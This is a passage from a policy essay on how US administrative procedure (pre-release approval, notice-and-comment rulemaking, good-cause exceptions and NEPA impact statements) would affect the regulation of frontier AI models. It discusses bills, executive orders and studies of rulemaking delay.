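The distinction between agency duties and company duties matters less under pre-release approval, in which a developer may not release a model until an agency clears it. Duties on the agency then also delay the developer. If officials must consult three departments, write a reasoned decision and prepare for a lawsuit before they can approve a model, the developer has to wait until they finish.

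Requiring approval also reverses the effect of an agency's inaction. Ordinary regulation is release by default, meaning a company is free to act until the agency writes a rule. Under hold by default, the company may not act until the agency says yes, so an idle agency blocks it. All of Bagley's reasons for expecting agencies to be slow then become objections to the review itself. Officials also have a motive for caution, because they will face hearings if they approve a model that does great harm, while few people will notice if a useful one arrives six months late. The three-step argument has a point here, since an approval system can block useful action as the procedures Bagley criticizes do.

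In 2023, when senators were discussing licenses for powerful AI systems, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed requiring approval in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The paper argued that companies update AI systems so often, weekly or even daily, that an audit might be obsolete before it was finished. Required sign-offs would create "veto points that opponents of AI could use to slow progress", and developers might move abroad. Auditors would also have to weigh privacy, safety, accuracy and other values against one another, with no scientific method for doing so. The established companies that helped write the first rules would gain from raising their rivals' costs. R Street preferred to rely on existing agencies, several of which can already order defective products off the market.

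R Street's complaint about veto points closely resembles Bagley's complaint about gatekeepers, though R Street does not cite him. The complaint is stronger when a review covers more. R Street was worried about assessments of algorithms throughout the economy, and a rule that delayed every weekly update to a hiring program would be absurd. A review limited to a few models and a few severe risks would involve far fewer decisions and fewer conflicts between values. It would still need a rule for when an updated model counts as new, and developers would have a reason to call every change minor.

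The idea returned in May 2026, when Hassett, the president's economic adviser, proposed releasing future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). It was unclear whether he meant mandatory testing. The draft order that followed was voluntary for developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, but Trump canceled it an hour before he was due to sign it, saying it might slow innovation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that he was also worried about competition from China. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 suggests that the length of the delay was one of the main disputes.

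Trump's AI adviser David Sacks then denied that the order could grow into an "FDA for AI", saying it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reproduces his post). This overstates the order's protection. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from halting Anthropic's models under another law.

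In October, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an AI approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Sky News Arabia's *“FDA” for Artificial Intelligence* gives his reasoning. A drug company has to convince the FDA that its product is safe, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and Hinton thinks AI companies should have to do at least as much. At present they decide for themselves when a product is ready. An analyst interviewed for the same article replied that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months, so a model that waited years for approval would be obsolete by the time it was released. He added that only the largest companies could afford the process, and proposed making developers buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause.

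The reply about speed is a good argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a weaker one against approval in general, because a review could be done in weeks. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article, raises a different problem for the insurance proposal. Liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, so the threat of having to pay is not an adequate deterrent. The article concludes that only licensing, testing before deployment and a legal power to stop a dangerous activity will work for such harms. It also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel, and argues that a company with those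 bills and public shareholders would find it very hard to pause.

This is the best reason for hold by default, but it supports it only for harms too large or too permanent to compensate. It doesn't justify holding back a model whose worst likely fault is bad legal advice, since a customer can sue over that.

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls FDA-style clearance "deeply flawed" for AI, but argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system now in place might be worse. When the Commerce Department halted Anthropic's models in June, the company had no published standard to meet and had to negotiate in private to get them back. The public learned the reasons from the press. Londoño writes that a system created by Congress would have to tie decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. He calls the present arrangement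 "a licensing system in disguise" and wants Congress to replace it with rules limited to significant risks. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) also reported doubts about whether the voluntary framework was really voluntary.

Under Londoño's argument, agency procedure has a use that Bagley's article does not discuss at length. Once an agency can stop a company from selling its product, the procedures that bind the agency also help protect the company from an official with a grudge. This protection is not guaranteed, and Londoño himself accuses the FDA of adding reviews for political reasons. An approval system still needs some of these procedures, though each will take time.

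### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that the bill would force developers to submit models for testing before release, and refers to "pre-market approvals". That description does not convey how unusual the bill's text is.

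The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever materials the department needs for it, which may include code, training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting those two duties. Deployment means giving anyone access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release, so the ban does not apply to models used only inside the company. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day.

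However, the bill has no pass mark or approval step. After testing, the department sends the developer a report on the risks and safety measures it found. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model the next day without breaking this law, even if the report was alarming. The bill therefore holds back models whose developers refuse to take part, whether or not the models are dangerous.

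It also sets no deadline for finishing a test. If "participate" means completing the tests, a department with a long queue could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely, which would in effect be hold by default. If it means enrolling and answering requests, the results might arrive after the release, and the public would have little protection on the day of release. Congress would have to settle which meaning applies.

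Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that it provides no new funding. The program would therefore start short of staff, which Bagley blames for much of the delay in government. The post says the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but it calls the duty to provide information, backed by fines, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into a more active one. According to Biometric Update, the fines would hurt even the largest companies. But the minimum comes to $365 million a year, which a company seeking a valuation near $2 trillion, as Common Dreams says Anthropic is, might be able to afford.

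The bill also puts duties on the agency, and Bagley's critique applies to only some of them. The department must set up the program within 90 days and, within 360, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight with recommended standards and licensing requirements. These deadlines push the agency to act, while another clause restricts it. If the 10^26 threshold becomes outdated, the secretary of energy can propose a new definition by rule, but it cannot take effect until Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update points out that better algorithms can greatly increase capability without a matching increase in computing, so dangerous systems might soon fall below the threshold. The department would then need both a rule and an act of Congress to cover them. This requirement is a procedure in Bagley's sense and resembles the Republican proposals he criticizes. A legislator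 who took his advice could delete the clause and keep every duty on developers.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford scholar quoted by Biometric Update, says that testing before deployment "is not enough" and that developers should also report harmful events afterwards. The bill has no standing system for such reports. *S. 2938*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

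Other proposals keep release as the default. A draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government stop a model only if the danger is imminent and very large, and only with a federal judge's order, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

### What delay costs under each default

A small calculation helps to separate the effect of the default from the effect of speed. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a chance p = 0.02 that a model is unsafe. In each month of use, an unsafe model does h = $10 billion of harm and a safe one brings b = $0.1 billion of benefit. A review takes D months and always reaches the right answer.

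If release is the default, people use the model during the review, so delay matters only if the model is unsafe, and the expected loss is p × h × D. If holding is the default, nobody uses the model until the review ends, so delay matters only if the model is safe, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × b × D.

| Default during review | Cost per month | 12-month review | 1-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
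| Release | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Hold | $0.098 billion | $1.18 billion | $0.098 billion |

With these figures, holding the model has about half the expected loss of releasing it. The agency's speed does not affect this ratio, because D multiplies both losses. Holding has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than b / (b + h), which is about 1 percent here. Someone who thinks that only one such model in 200 is unsafe should therefore prefer release, even with a slow agency.

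Speed still matters a great deal, because a one-month review under the worse default costs $0.2 billion, while a twelve-month review under the better one costs $1.18 billion. Any procedure that adds a month to the agency's work costs $200 million per model if people are using the model during the review and $98 million if they are not, so it has to improve the agency's decisions by at least that much. Bagley's suspicion of procedure is therefore relevant under both defaults.

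The hard part is knowing p. The chief executive of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 percent, according to Common Dreams, but that is a guess about the technology as a whole and is little help in estimating p for a particular model. The benefit is uncertain too. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn companies that build on frontier models that even a 30-day review could delay their access to new capabilities. A model that is good at finding software flaws would also help defenders, so holding it back could do harm that b does not include.

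Holding back an American model prevents less harm if a foreign rival would release an equally dangerous one anyway. With the figures above, release becomes the better default once a little more than half of the expected harm would happen regardless. Trump's worry about China is therefore relevant, but it depends on how close the rivals are and how much of the harm would cross borders, and he would need evidence for both.

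The calculation also assumes that harm builds up month by month and stops when the review ends. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and an agency that finds a danger a month later cannot get them back. A faster review then does little to reduce the harm from release by default, because most of that harm may come after the review. The case for holding a release during review is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights.

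A hurried reviewer may also make more mistakes. Suppose an unsafe model that passes review stays in use for another twelve months. Each percentage point that a faster review adds to the share of unsafe models missed then costs $24 million. Under hold by default, cutting the review from twelve months to one saves about $1.08 billion, so the cut is worthwhile until the faster review misses about 45 percentage points more of the unsafe models. Under release by default, the saving is $2.2 billion and the break-even point is about 92 points. A slow review does little good if people are already using the dangerous model during it. When the model is held, a faster review only brings the benefits forward, and a poor one can release a dangerous model that was harming nobody. If hurried reviewers also rejected more safe models, each percentage point would cost about $12 million if the models stayed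 off the market for a year.

An agency can limit the damage from a quick decision by continuing to test after release and requiring developers to report problems, as Ho suggests. That works for models that developers run on their own computers and can switch off.

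## Notice and comment

An agency that wants to require safety tests or incident reports from every frontier developer needs a rule, and most rules have to go through notice and comment. The APA itself requires so little that an official in 1946 could have completed the paperwork for a simple rule in a few pages.

### How the requirement grew

Federal judges added most of the work that notice and comment now involves. In a well-known 1977 case, the FDA had ordered producers of smoked fish to heat it enough to prevent botulism, and a whitefish company objected that the heat would ruin its product. An appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the company because the FDA had neither disclosed the scientific data behind the rule nor answered the objection. After decisions like this, agencies could not predict which comments a judge would consider important, so, according to Bagley, they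 answer all the substantive ones, often at great length.

Agencies' explanations of their final rules grew longer too. In 1968 the federal appeals court in Washington warned agencies not to take literally the APA's call for a "concise general statement". For example, Caputo points out that for its 2024 revision of the air quality standard for fine soot, the EPA needed three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and introduced the rule with a 200-page explanation.

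Courts also require a final rule that departs from its proposal to be a "logical outgrowth" of it. Suppose Commerce proposes that developers report on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and commenters persuade it that a threshold based on what a model can do would work better. If the proposal never raised that possibility, Commerce may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. An agency that changes a rule substantially in response to comments therefore risks having to repeat the process.

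Agencies respond by doing most of the work before they publish a proposed rule. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) describes showing students in his administrative law course court opinions that rejected agencies' notices, then asking them to imagine leading the team that drafts the notice for a major rule. The students soon conclude that the team would need thousands of hours and that the notice would be hundreds of pages long. Pierce quotes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who wrote that a rule "must be essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage" to survive in court.

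In the 1970s the Supreme Court removed some of the procedural burden on agencies. It ruled in 1973 that agencies did not have to hold trial-like hearings for most rules, and in 1978, in *Vermont Yankee*, that judges could not require procedures beyond those in the APA. But judges continued to examine agencies' reasoning closely, so agencies that expect this scrutiny still have to write long explanations.

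### White House review

Congress created OIRA in 1980 to check whether agencies needed the information they demanded from the public. The next year President Reagan barred major rules from taking effect until the office had reviewed their costs and benefits and approved them. President Clinton kept this arrangement because it let the White House hold agencies to its own priorities, but he set a 90-day limit on reviews. Many observers had expected him to end it, since one of its purposes had been to slow agencies down.

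OIRA reviewed 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Reviews were shorter in the early 1990s, even though there were many more of them. Some rules wait far longer than average, including a worker safety rule that spent three years at the office.

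Case studies of such delays cannot show how much White House review slows rulemaking in general. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analyzed 150 EPA rules and found almost no association between White House review and how long a rule took. One explanation is that two or three months of review makes little difference to a rule that takes years. It would matter much more for a short rule about AI incidents, which the White House would normally review both as a proposal and in final form.

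The review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. Steven Croley examined eight years of OIRA's meeting records and found that narrow interests, including industry, took part at twice the rate of broad ones such as public interest groups. Researchers have found an even larger gap among the people who submit comments.

### Who comments

Bagley relies on three main studies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules at four agencies and found that businesses submitted nine comments for each one from a public interest group. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, where industry wrote 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Cary Coglianese looked at three years of EPA rules on hazardous waste and found that industry submitted 67 percent of the comments and environmental groups 2 percent.

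Counting comments does not show who influenced the rule, so the Yackees also compared final rules with what commenters had asked for. They found that agencies appeared to move rules toward what businesses wanted but not toward what other groups wanted. Businesses also submitted higher-quality comments. Wagner and her colleagues found that the EPA was more likely to weaken rules that received more comments.

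These associations have more than one possible explanation. A company may know that a filter costs twice what the agency assumed, and the comment period exists to correct such errors. Ambitious rules also attract more comments and can be weakened further. Bagley favors a less innocent explanation, which he takes from Wagner. The law does not limit how much material anyone may submit, so industry sends thousands of pages of technical detail. The agency must deal with all of it, and smaller groups cannot afford to check it. The agency then gives most attention to whoever is likely to sue.

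Much of the influence comes before the comment period. Because a proposal must be nearly final when an agency publishes it, lobbyists have good reason to reach the staff beforehand. In the air pollution study, industry had 170 times as many contacts with the EPA (meetings, letters and phone calls) as public interest groups had before the proposals. Kimberly Krawiec found that financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93 percent of federal agencies' outside contacts before the proposal of the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. Cutting back the public comment period without addressing these private contacts could make the imbalance worse.

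A rule on frontier AI might produce a somewhat different pattern. Several AI safety groups have technical staff who could write detailed comments, and companies that buy AI services might disagree with those that sell them. But the developers run most of the tests and know what their internal models can do. An outside group could criticize a 72-hour reporting deadline but would have trouble disproving a developer's claim that confirming a result takes two weeks.

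### How slow is rulemaking?

In the study that Pierce criticizes, the Yackees collected 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990 and measured the time from each proposal to the final rule. Most rules took less than a year, and the great majority took less than two. Rules from after 1975 took only a little longer on average than earlier ones, although many scholars say procedure had become much heavier by then.

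An earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements might even speed up rulemaking, though this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. Agencies may give priority to the rules that need the most review, in which case the requirements themselves would explain little of the speed.

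Pierce thinks the Interior Department study measured the wrong thing, because an agency may work on a rule for years before it publishes the proposal that starts the public process. Wagner and her colleagues are among the few who have measured that earlier period. For the 90 EPA rules they studied, it averaged four years, compared with one and a half years from proposal to final rule. The EPA continued to revise many of the rules after they were final, in response to petitions and lawsuits.

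Pierce uses these figures to estimate what the Yackees would have found if they had counted the work done before proposal. If a rule spends 4 years in preparation for every 1.5 years after proposal, a rule that took 2 years after proposal took about 7.3 years in all. This estimate is too bold because it assumes that ordinary Interior Department rules need as much preparation as EPA limits on toxic pollution, but Pierce says elsewhere in the same article that most rules are uncontroversial and that agencies can issue them quickly.

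Pierce's stronger objection, which Bagley borrows, is that ossification concerns only high-stakes rules. Agencies issue only about 100 economically significant rules a year, so a sample that includes every routine rule will be mostly routine rules. Pierce also rejects 1975 as a dividing line, because courts had made rulemaking harder before then and the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier in 1973 and 1978. Comparing rules from before and after 1975 therefore does not compare a period of light procedure with one of heavy procedure.

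Pierce admits that nobody had systematically studied a large number of economically significant rules. Most of the evidence on his side came from one or a few rules at a time. *What Regulatory Ossification*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine, criticizes this kind of argument. It acknowledges cases such as an EPA rule that needed five years of analysis, but concludes from broader data that there is no government-wide problem. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, partly met Pierce's request for systematic study. It found that 58 significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Workplace safety is an extreme case because the law requires more than ordinary notice and comment for those standards.

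The two sides are mostly describing different rules. Agencies issue routine rules quickly but can take many years over controversial ones, and a binding safety rule for the richest technology companies in the country would be controversial.

It is harder to tell how much of the delay comes from procedure. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had also set a deadline. The basic procedures were the same, so part of the delay must depend on how much politicians want the rule. Congress could therefore try giving an agency a year to write an AI reporting rule, without changing the APA, although a rushed agency might write a rule that fails in court.

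States face similar questions, and some already have frontier-model laws. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found evidence that their agencies issue numerous rules despite procedural constraints. The survey relies on officials' views of their own agencies, and few of those agencies have regulated anything like a frontier developer.

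Any claim that rulemaking is too slow also needs a standard of comparison. Pierce suggests the period before 1906, when Congress first combined required procedures with court review of an agency's decisions. In 1852, after many deadly boiler explosions on steamboats, Congress created a board of inspectors that could make rules and license operators. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it didn't have to follow any other procedure, and no court could review its work. According to Pierce, it took all the necessary actions within five years. The board is a useful example of light procedure, but five years is close to the average for the EPA's air pollution rules, so the example does little to show that the old system was faster.

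### The Clean Water Act rule

Bagley's main example of procedure gone wrong is a rule about wetlands. The Clean Water Act protects "the waters of the United States", and in 2001 and 2006 the Supreme Court held that the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers had interpreted those words too broadly. The agencies then began work on a clearer definition. They consulted widely, brought in independent scientists and reviewed 1,200 published studies.

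The hardest question was which wetlands are close enough to a protected river or lake to be protected too. In April 2014 the agencies proposed to cover waters within a "reasonable proximity". They admitted that this standard might be uncertain and asked for comments on alternatives, including fixed distances. The whole rule drew more than a million comments, and most of those on this point called the proposal too vague or too broad. The most common request was for a firm limit, so the final rule of June 2015 included one.

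Several states sued, arguing among other things that the fixed distances were not a logical outgrowth of the proposal, although many of them had asked for fixed distances. A federal appeals court called the rulemaking process "facially suspect" and blocked the rule nationwide. After President Trump took office, the agencies suspended the rule while they worked on repealing it. In January 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the appeals court had lacked jurisdiction to block the rule. That August, a judge in South Carolina found the suspension unlawful because the agencies had adopted it without notice and comment, and the 2015 rule came back into force. Two other courts had already blocked it in 24 states, so the new rule applied in about half the country and the old ones in the rest.

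The dispute continued after Bagley's article appeared. The agencies repealed the rule in 2019 and replaced it in 2020. A court struck down the replacement in 2021, and the agencies issued another definition in January 2023. Four months later the Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly, and the agencies had to change their definition again.

Bagley blames early lawsuits, excessive notice and comment, and the strict use of the logical outgrowth test. The last criticism is the most convincing, because the agencies had asked about fixed distances and then adopted what commenters wanted. Procedure is less clearly to blame for the rest. Landowners and environmentalists disagreed about how much land the federal government should control, two administrations took opposite sides, and the justices changed the meaning of the law. Simpler rulemaking would have produced an answer sooner, but it would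 also have let the next president reverse that answer more quickly. In August 2018, the notice and comment requirement stopped an administration from setting aside environmental protections without consulting the public.

### Rulemaking and the pace of AI

Wetlands change slowly, so a rule about them that arrives five years late can still be useful. AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the top model changed about every seven weeks. The rough estimates below compare this figure with the length of each stage of rulemaking.

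| Stage | Typical length | Changes of top model |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day comment period | 9 weeks | 1 |
| One White House review | 11 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| Proposal to final rule, EPA air pollution study | 1.5 years | 11 |
| Preparation and rulemaking, same study | 5.5 years | 41 |

A new leading model does not necessarily bring a new danger, and a rule that requires reports of severe test results could apply to models nobody foresaw when the agency wrote it. Rules that depend on technical details, such as a computing threshold, become outdated sooner. The logical outgrowth test makes this worse, because an agency that updated the threshold between the proposal and the final rule might have to repeat the comment period.

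The Commerce Department's attempt to collect reports on large training runs shows another way that time can defeat a rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the department to obtain information from the developers of the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries important to national defense. The department ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Companies would report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a very large computing cluster. They would then answer questions on subjects such as safety test results and the protection of model weights.

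The comment period lasted 30 days and ended on October 11. The department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, and the proposal never took effect. Almost 15 months had passed since the order, which is quick for a federal rule. Most of that time came before the proposal, as Pierce would expect. Finishing sooner would have given the rule some protection, because the new administration would ordinarily have had to take comments before repealing a final rule, though it could have stopped enforcing the rule without taking comments.

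### Rules without prior comment

The APA lets agencies skip the comment period when they have "good cause" to find it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency must state its reasons, and a court may reject them. Judges generally accept emergencies more readily than an agency's wish to move faster. The Federal Reserve has used this exception when changing the interest it pays on banks' reserves. Its notices for two such changes, in 2017 and 2018, used identical wording to explain why it could not wait for comments.

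Pandemic rules are the largest recent example. GAO reviewed major rules that agencies expedited between January 2013 and January 2025 and counted 55 that responded to COVID-19. Agencies claimed good cause for 41 of them. An AI regulator could make a similar case if it learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on a widely used model and needed every developer to check for it within days. Its case would be much weaker for a general reporting system that officials had been discussing for two years.

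Agencies that skip the proposal often issue an interim final rule and invite comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies asked for comments on 99 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed, and received some on 94 percent. Its 2012 report on major rules issued without a proposal found that agencies had requested comments on only 63 percent. By the time the public can comment, officials have committed themselves to a text and companies may have spent money complying with it, and both are reasons not to change it.

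Faster rulemaking can also mean less analysis. Agencies reported on the economic effects of only 66 percent of the rules in GAO's review, and the pandemic rules were less likely to include this information. Congress is supposed to have 60 days to consider canceling a major rule before it takes effect, but agencies have frequently set earlier dates, according to another GAO report. Health officials explained that their rules were so long and complex that preparing them for publication could take weeks.

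A separate exception covers military and foreign affairs functions. An agency that qualifies for it doesn't need to show urgency. The exception suits decisions about troops or negotiations with another government, but AI policy often mixes domestic and foreign concerns. Limits on selling chips abroad fit the exception easily, while a rule requiring American developers to test models that American customers will use does not, even if officials cite competition with China.

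Export controls have the broadest exemption, which also covered the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department used it for the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an interim final rule published on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and rivals such as China remained largely barred from buying them. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

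The rule took effect at once, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and to send comments. Chip makers and cloud companies objected strongly. On May 13, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it, with a formal notice to follow.

Skipping prior comment let Commerce finish a complicated rule before the change of president, which it had failed to do with the reporting proposal. But the rule did not last. The new administration could stop enforcement with an announcement, as Bagley's account of inaction predicts, and no company had spent years relying on the rule. Prior comments might have exposed problems with the country limits earlier, or might only have delayed the rule so long that it was never finalized. Commerce has continued to use interim rules for chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on overseas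 data centers. Skipping prior comment is easier to defend for these controls, since a Chinese developer with advance notice could rent or buy as much computing as possible before the rule took effect.

### Whether AI makes commenting cheaper

The internet made it easy to send a comment, which was supposed to bring ordinary people into rulemaking, but finding the right proposal, understanding it and writing something useful still took time and expertise. Mass campaigns sometimes produced huge numbers of short messages for or against a rule, which gave the agency little it could use.

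AI tools lower some of the costs of commenting that the internet did not. A small group could use a model to find the parts of a 200-page proposal that affect its members, compare them with the agency's earlier rules and draft a detailed response. This would most help people who previously could not afford a lawyer or an engineer. Large companies would also save money, but they could already afford to comment. If nothing else changed, AI would make participation more equal.

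A company can use AI to turn private data on its costs or its models into many more pages of comments, but no tool gives its critics the same data. The agency also has more to read. Suppose an agency receives 50 detailed comments and spends 20 hours on each, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI halves the time per comment but leads people to send three times as many, the agency needs 1,500 hours. It saves time only if its tools reduce the time per comment by a larger factor than the number of comments grows.

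Caputo is more hopeful. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, and he thinks they could use it to process masses of comments while courts, Congress and the public use it to examine the agencies' reasoning. A reader could use AI to ask which assumptions in a long record matter most to the result, instead of just checking that the record exists. The tools would need testing for each kind of task, because a court could strike down a rule if the agency's software had filed an important objection as a duplicate.

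Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing and updates. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. A large enough change to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies and would need new procedure. He expects the total burden to fall, because an agency could rely on one evaluation for many decisions. That is plausible for a tool that stays the same for years. But if the underlying model changes every few months, the agency would have to repeat the evaluation each time or keep using an outdated version.

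An agency that regulates frontier developers may also find that the best tools for reading their comments come from the same companies. Even if the vendor were honest, its software would be summarizing objections to its own business. The agency could check samples by hand or compare summaries from rival companies' models, though either would take up some of the time it hoped to save. Wagner's proposal to limit how much each party may submit would help more directly. A developer limited to 30 pages would have to choose its best evidence, and a small group could read the whole submission.

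## Impact statements and company safety documents

An agency that writes an impact statement must look for faults in its own plan and publish what it finds before it acts, whereas in a comment period outsiders look for the faults. Bagley counts required studies among the obstacles that make up proceduralism. Several states now have a comparable requirement for AI companies, which must describe in writing the risks of their models and how they control those risks. Agencies have written impact statements for more than fifty years, and their experience is a useful guide to what the companies' documents might achieve.

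### What the National Environmental Policy Act requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in 1970. It was the first federal statute to require impact statements, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. An agency must write one for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Granting a federal permit counts as an action, so a privately financed pipeline can trigger the requirement.

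The agency first considers how serious the effects are likely to be. It can exempt whole categories of routine work, such as repaving a road. If it is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment and then either makes a finding of no significant impact or prepares a full statement. A full statement covers the foreseeable effects, the harm the agency cannot avoid, the resources the project would permanently use up, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Agencies have traditionally published a draft for comment, answered the comments in a final version, and waited at least 30 days before announcing a decision.

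None of this requires the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court settled that in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A developer wanted to build a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, and the Forest Service studied the effects before granting a permit. Its impact statement predicted the loss of 15 percent of the local mule deer, while the state's game department feared the loss of half. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to limit the damage and a worst-case analysis.

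The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. According to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington's history, the justices held that NEPA requires agencies to discuss mitigation in enough detail but not to adopt a mitigation plan. They wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it expected to lose every deer, because NEPA forbids "uninformed" action rather than "unwise" action. An appeals court later quoted those words when it upheld the Interior Department's plan to reintroduce wolves, in a decision included in the Council on Environmental Quality's *2000 NEPA Caselaw*.

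The justices based this on NEPA's text. The statute opens with broad goals for the environment, but its specific commands concern what an agency must study and publish. The idea is that officials who have to describe the damage in public will often reconsider, and that voters and Congress can use the information if they don't. The Forest Service won the case, but nobody ever built the ski resort.

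### Length, time and lawsuits

Few federal decisions get a full environmental impact statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) estimates that NEPA covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, counted 1,903 full statements completed from 2010 to 2024, about 127 a year. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) estimates that agencies handle about 99 percent of their analyses with exemptions or short assessments.

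The median full impact statement was 490 pages long in 2016 and 312 in 2019, according to the R Street Institute (2021). In 2023 Congress limited the statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them.

The median time from the public notice that starts the process to the final impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41 percent of statements within two years. But 15 statements in CEQ's data took between 13 and 14 years. These figures include pauses, for example when an applicant changes its plans or a state raises an objection. Agencies have not consistently recorded the pauses, so the time spent on analysis is shorter than the totals by an unknown amount.

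Plaintiffs file more than 100 NEPA cases a year on average, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time*, a 2026 article from the law firm Holland & Hart. That is about one lawsuit for every thousand federal actions, but the lawsuits concentrate on large projects. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 projects for which agencies completed full impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 percent of them before construction, and over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. NEPA can therefore delay projects that environmentalists want as well as those they oppose.

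Federal appeals courts decided 32 NEPA cases in 2025, and the government won 72 percent of them outright, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals. It won 12 of the 14 cases about full impact statements but only 9 of the 15 about shorter assessments. R Street found a similar pattern across agencies. Those that finish their reviews quickly, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to be sued, and agencies that took longer over their documents tended to do better in court. This fits Bagley's account of agencies that write to satisfy judges, but the correlation may have another cause. Some agencies may lose because they used a short assessment for a harmful project that needed a full statement, and lengthening the assessment would not fix that mistake.

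### Whether statements change projects

The best evidence that NEPA changes projects comes from the short assessments. An agency can avoid the full statement if it reduces a project's effects enough to call them insignificant, so it has a reason to move a road away from a wetland or promise to replant a hillside. Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) argues that these bargains have become one of the law's main effects. On this account, the prospect of having to write a full statement improves projects more than writing one does. The paper also criticizes the law for letting agencies rely on predictions that they rarely check afterward.

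*The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (Culhane, 1987) compared 239 predictions from 29 statements for completed projects with what had happened. Few of the predictions were plainly wrong, but only about 30 percent were clearly close to the result. Many were too vague to test, and a statement can satisfy a court even when its predictions are that vague.

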